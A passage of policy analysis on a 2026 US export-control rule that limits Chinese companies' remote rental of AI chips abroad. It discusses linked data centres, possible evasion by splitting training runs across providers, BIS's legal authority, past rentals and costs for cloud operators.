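In return, the limit is easy to check. A provider can work out the TPP from its orders without guessing the utilization or how much of the computing went into one model. The limit also applies whether the customer is training a model, generating text for reinforcement learning or serving users. This avoids the classification problem that runs such as INTELLECT-2 create for other monitoring schemes, except where a customer claims to run a recommender system.

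### Linked sites and separate providers

Unlike Executive Order 14110, which counted only machines in a single data centre, the new rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Digital links count as well as physical ones, and the published summaries mention no minimum speed or maximum distance. A developer therefore gets no advantage under this rule just by using a training method that works over slow links.

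Suppose a provider rents a Chinese developer 400 H100s at each of three sites, and the developer trains one model across them with DiLoCo. Each site provides 6.3 million TPP, about half the limit, but together they provide 19 million. The sites hold copies of the same model and regularly synchronize them, which seems close to the definition. The provider could still argue that it runs the sites separately and that only the customer's software connects them. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether their capacity is counted together, and to consider keeping covered customers separate from the rest. The firm also suggests commenting to BIS on how capacity should be added up.

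The result is less certain if the three sites belong to three unrelated companies. Competing providers do not normally share workloads or operate as a single pool, but the customer's software could make them do so during a training run. The definition, as the law firms describe it, does not require common ownership, so a court might find that the sites were linked. But the licence requirement also depends on knowledge, and each provider might not know about the other two. A supplier would not find out from one data centre's customer checks either, because those cover who the customer is and who owns it, not what it rents elsewhere.

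A company could use this gap for runs near the EU threshold. If it rented 88 H100 servers from each of five unrelated providers, each provider would supply 11.1 million TPP, just under the limit. Together, the 3,520 chips would perform 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. By the formula of Charles and colleagues, training in five separate groups takes about 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same quality, so the model would be about as good as one from a single-cluster run of 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still more than twice the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. The groups would need only ordinary internet connections between them, but nobody has published a DiLoCo run on this scale.

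The plan becomes unrealistic for larger runs. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, the company would need at least 43 unrelated providers, and with that many groups the same formula puts the quality penalty at about 2.4 times the compute. None of the providers could have other large Chinese customers, because those customers' rentals seem to count towards the same total. So the rule is much harder to evade for frontier runs than for runs about the size of DeepSeek-V3 or a few times larger.

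Nvidia or BIS would have the best chance of noticing a divided run. Nvidia supplies chips to many competing providers, so it could see the same customer's name in several sets of checks. However, server makers that sell directly to data centres may hold some of these records. BIS can compare licence applications and the monthly reports from the five countries. But a provider that stays under the limit in Norway or Japan has no reason to apply for a licence, and the rule creates no register that would add up the smaller rentals.

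The law also depends on accurate information about ownership. According to the preamble, quoted in National Law Review, the checks are meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". They can expose a known subsidiary, such as ByteDance's Spring in Singapore, but are less useful against a newly formed company whose owners conceal who is paying for the chips.

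### Whether BIS can regulate renting

BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is very unusual. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). WilmerHale sees the announcement as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

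BIS bases the rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale argues that the rule seems to extend the agency's authority under that act, because it regulates a service that companies outside the United States provide. BIS's own record supports the criticism. For years the agency advised that its rules did not cover the service, then asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the power to regulate it.

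The rule can be defended as a control on hardware. Export law has long restricted how foreign buyers may use American goods, and renting chips to a Chinese company is one way a data centre can use them. This argument seems fairly convincing when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre that has already signed up a Chinese tenant. It is weaker when the chips have been in place for a year and only the user changes, because the "transfer" is then hard to distinguish from the service that BIS used to treat as exempt.

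The rule also depends on chips having been exported, so National Law Review concludes that it does not cover chips in American data centres. A Chinese company that can't rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia without a licence could still try to rent them in Virginia. The Institute for Security and Technology says the Remote Access Security Act is meant to bring some foreign use of US-based chips under export control law, which would narrow this gap.

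### Whether past rentals were illegal

BIS also claims that some earlier rentals broke the October 2023 rule. According to the preamble, the words "for an entity" have always covered direct delivery and also cases where a Chinese company paid for the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the data centre's "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the centre's total computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the rule in either of these ways to report themselves.

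The older rule, as BIS now reads it, therefore works alongside the new limit. One depends on the customer's share of a data centre and the other on the amount of computing power. These made-up examples show how the results differ:

| Foreign data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Over 12,000,000 TPP | Over half the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s | all 500 | no | yes |
| 2,000 H100s | 1,500 | yes | yes |
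| 5,000 H100s | 500 | no | no |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | yes | no |

A small provider with a single Chinese tenant could therefore be in breach without coming near the new limit. The Osaka site where Tencent is reportedly the only user would also fail the older test.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban had existed since 2023 without the industry noticing. The October 2023 wording can support BIS's reading, since a chip bought to serve one customer is in a sense "for" that customer. But the test of more than half the computing power seems new, and companies had reason to rely on BIS's old advice. Nvidia, which follows these rules closely, said they allowed such clouds "by design". A company that reports itself now would also admit to a violation that a court might later decide never happened.

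Nvidia's own condition, which it announced shortly before the rule, is a similar test. If operators measure the required 51% of non-Chinese business by computing power at each site, no Chinese customer can have more than 49%, which satisfies BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. But at a data centre with 1,600 or more H100s, an operator could meet Nvidia's condition and still need a licence, because 49% of 1,600 is 784 chips, which exceeds the new limit.

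### Costs and displacement

Customers who reach the limit can usually pay for legal checks, since renting 758 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour costs about $13 million a year. Providers also need to know who owns their smaller customers, because many small rentals to covered companies can add up to more than 12,000,000 TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers and operators to the information they now need, and advises companies to estimate how much revenue they would lose if a service had to stop.

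That loss could be much larger than the cost of the checks. A neocloud such as Nscale, which got most of its 2025 revenue from ByteDance, has to get a licence, find other customers quickly or reduce the service to below the limit. American providers also have to worry about possible restrictions on data centres they operate abroad, which President Trump has talked about, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say it is unclear what policy might follow. Commentary from early December, including Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), describes the rule with its original limit of 12,000,000 TPP.

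Foreign operators might ignore the rule. BIS's main threat is to cut off their supply of chips, for example by putting them on the Entity List. Legal 500 reports that countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or new licence requirements. These threats matter more to a provider that wants to buy each new generation of Nvidia hardware than to one that already has the chips it needs and a customer willing to pay well to use them.

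Chinese companies that lose access could turn to Chinese chips, which is the usual argument against restricting rentals. By ChinaTalk's estimates, they would have to more than double their stock of Chinese-made chips to replace everything they rent abroad. They are unlikely to do this quickly, but suddenly losing this much supply would give them a strong reason to buy whatever Chinese manufacturers can produce.

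The rule also tightens the checks on foreign factories that make chips to Chinese designs, which makes that alternative harder. Chinese companies can still apply to buy H200s under the January terms, rent smaller amounts from several providers or look for capacity in the United States. Licences for existing rentals are also possible, because BIS will consider applications case by case.
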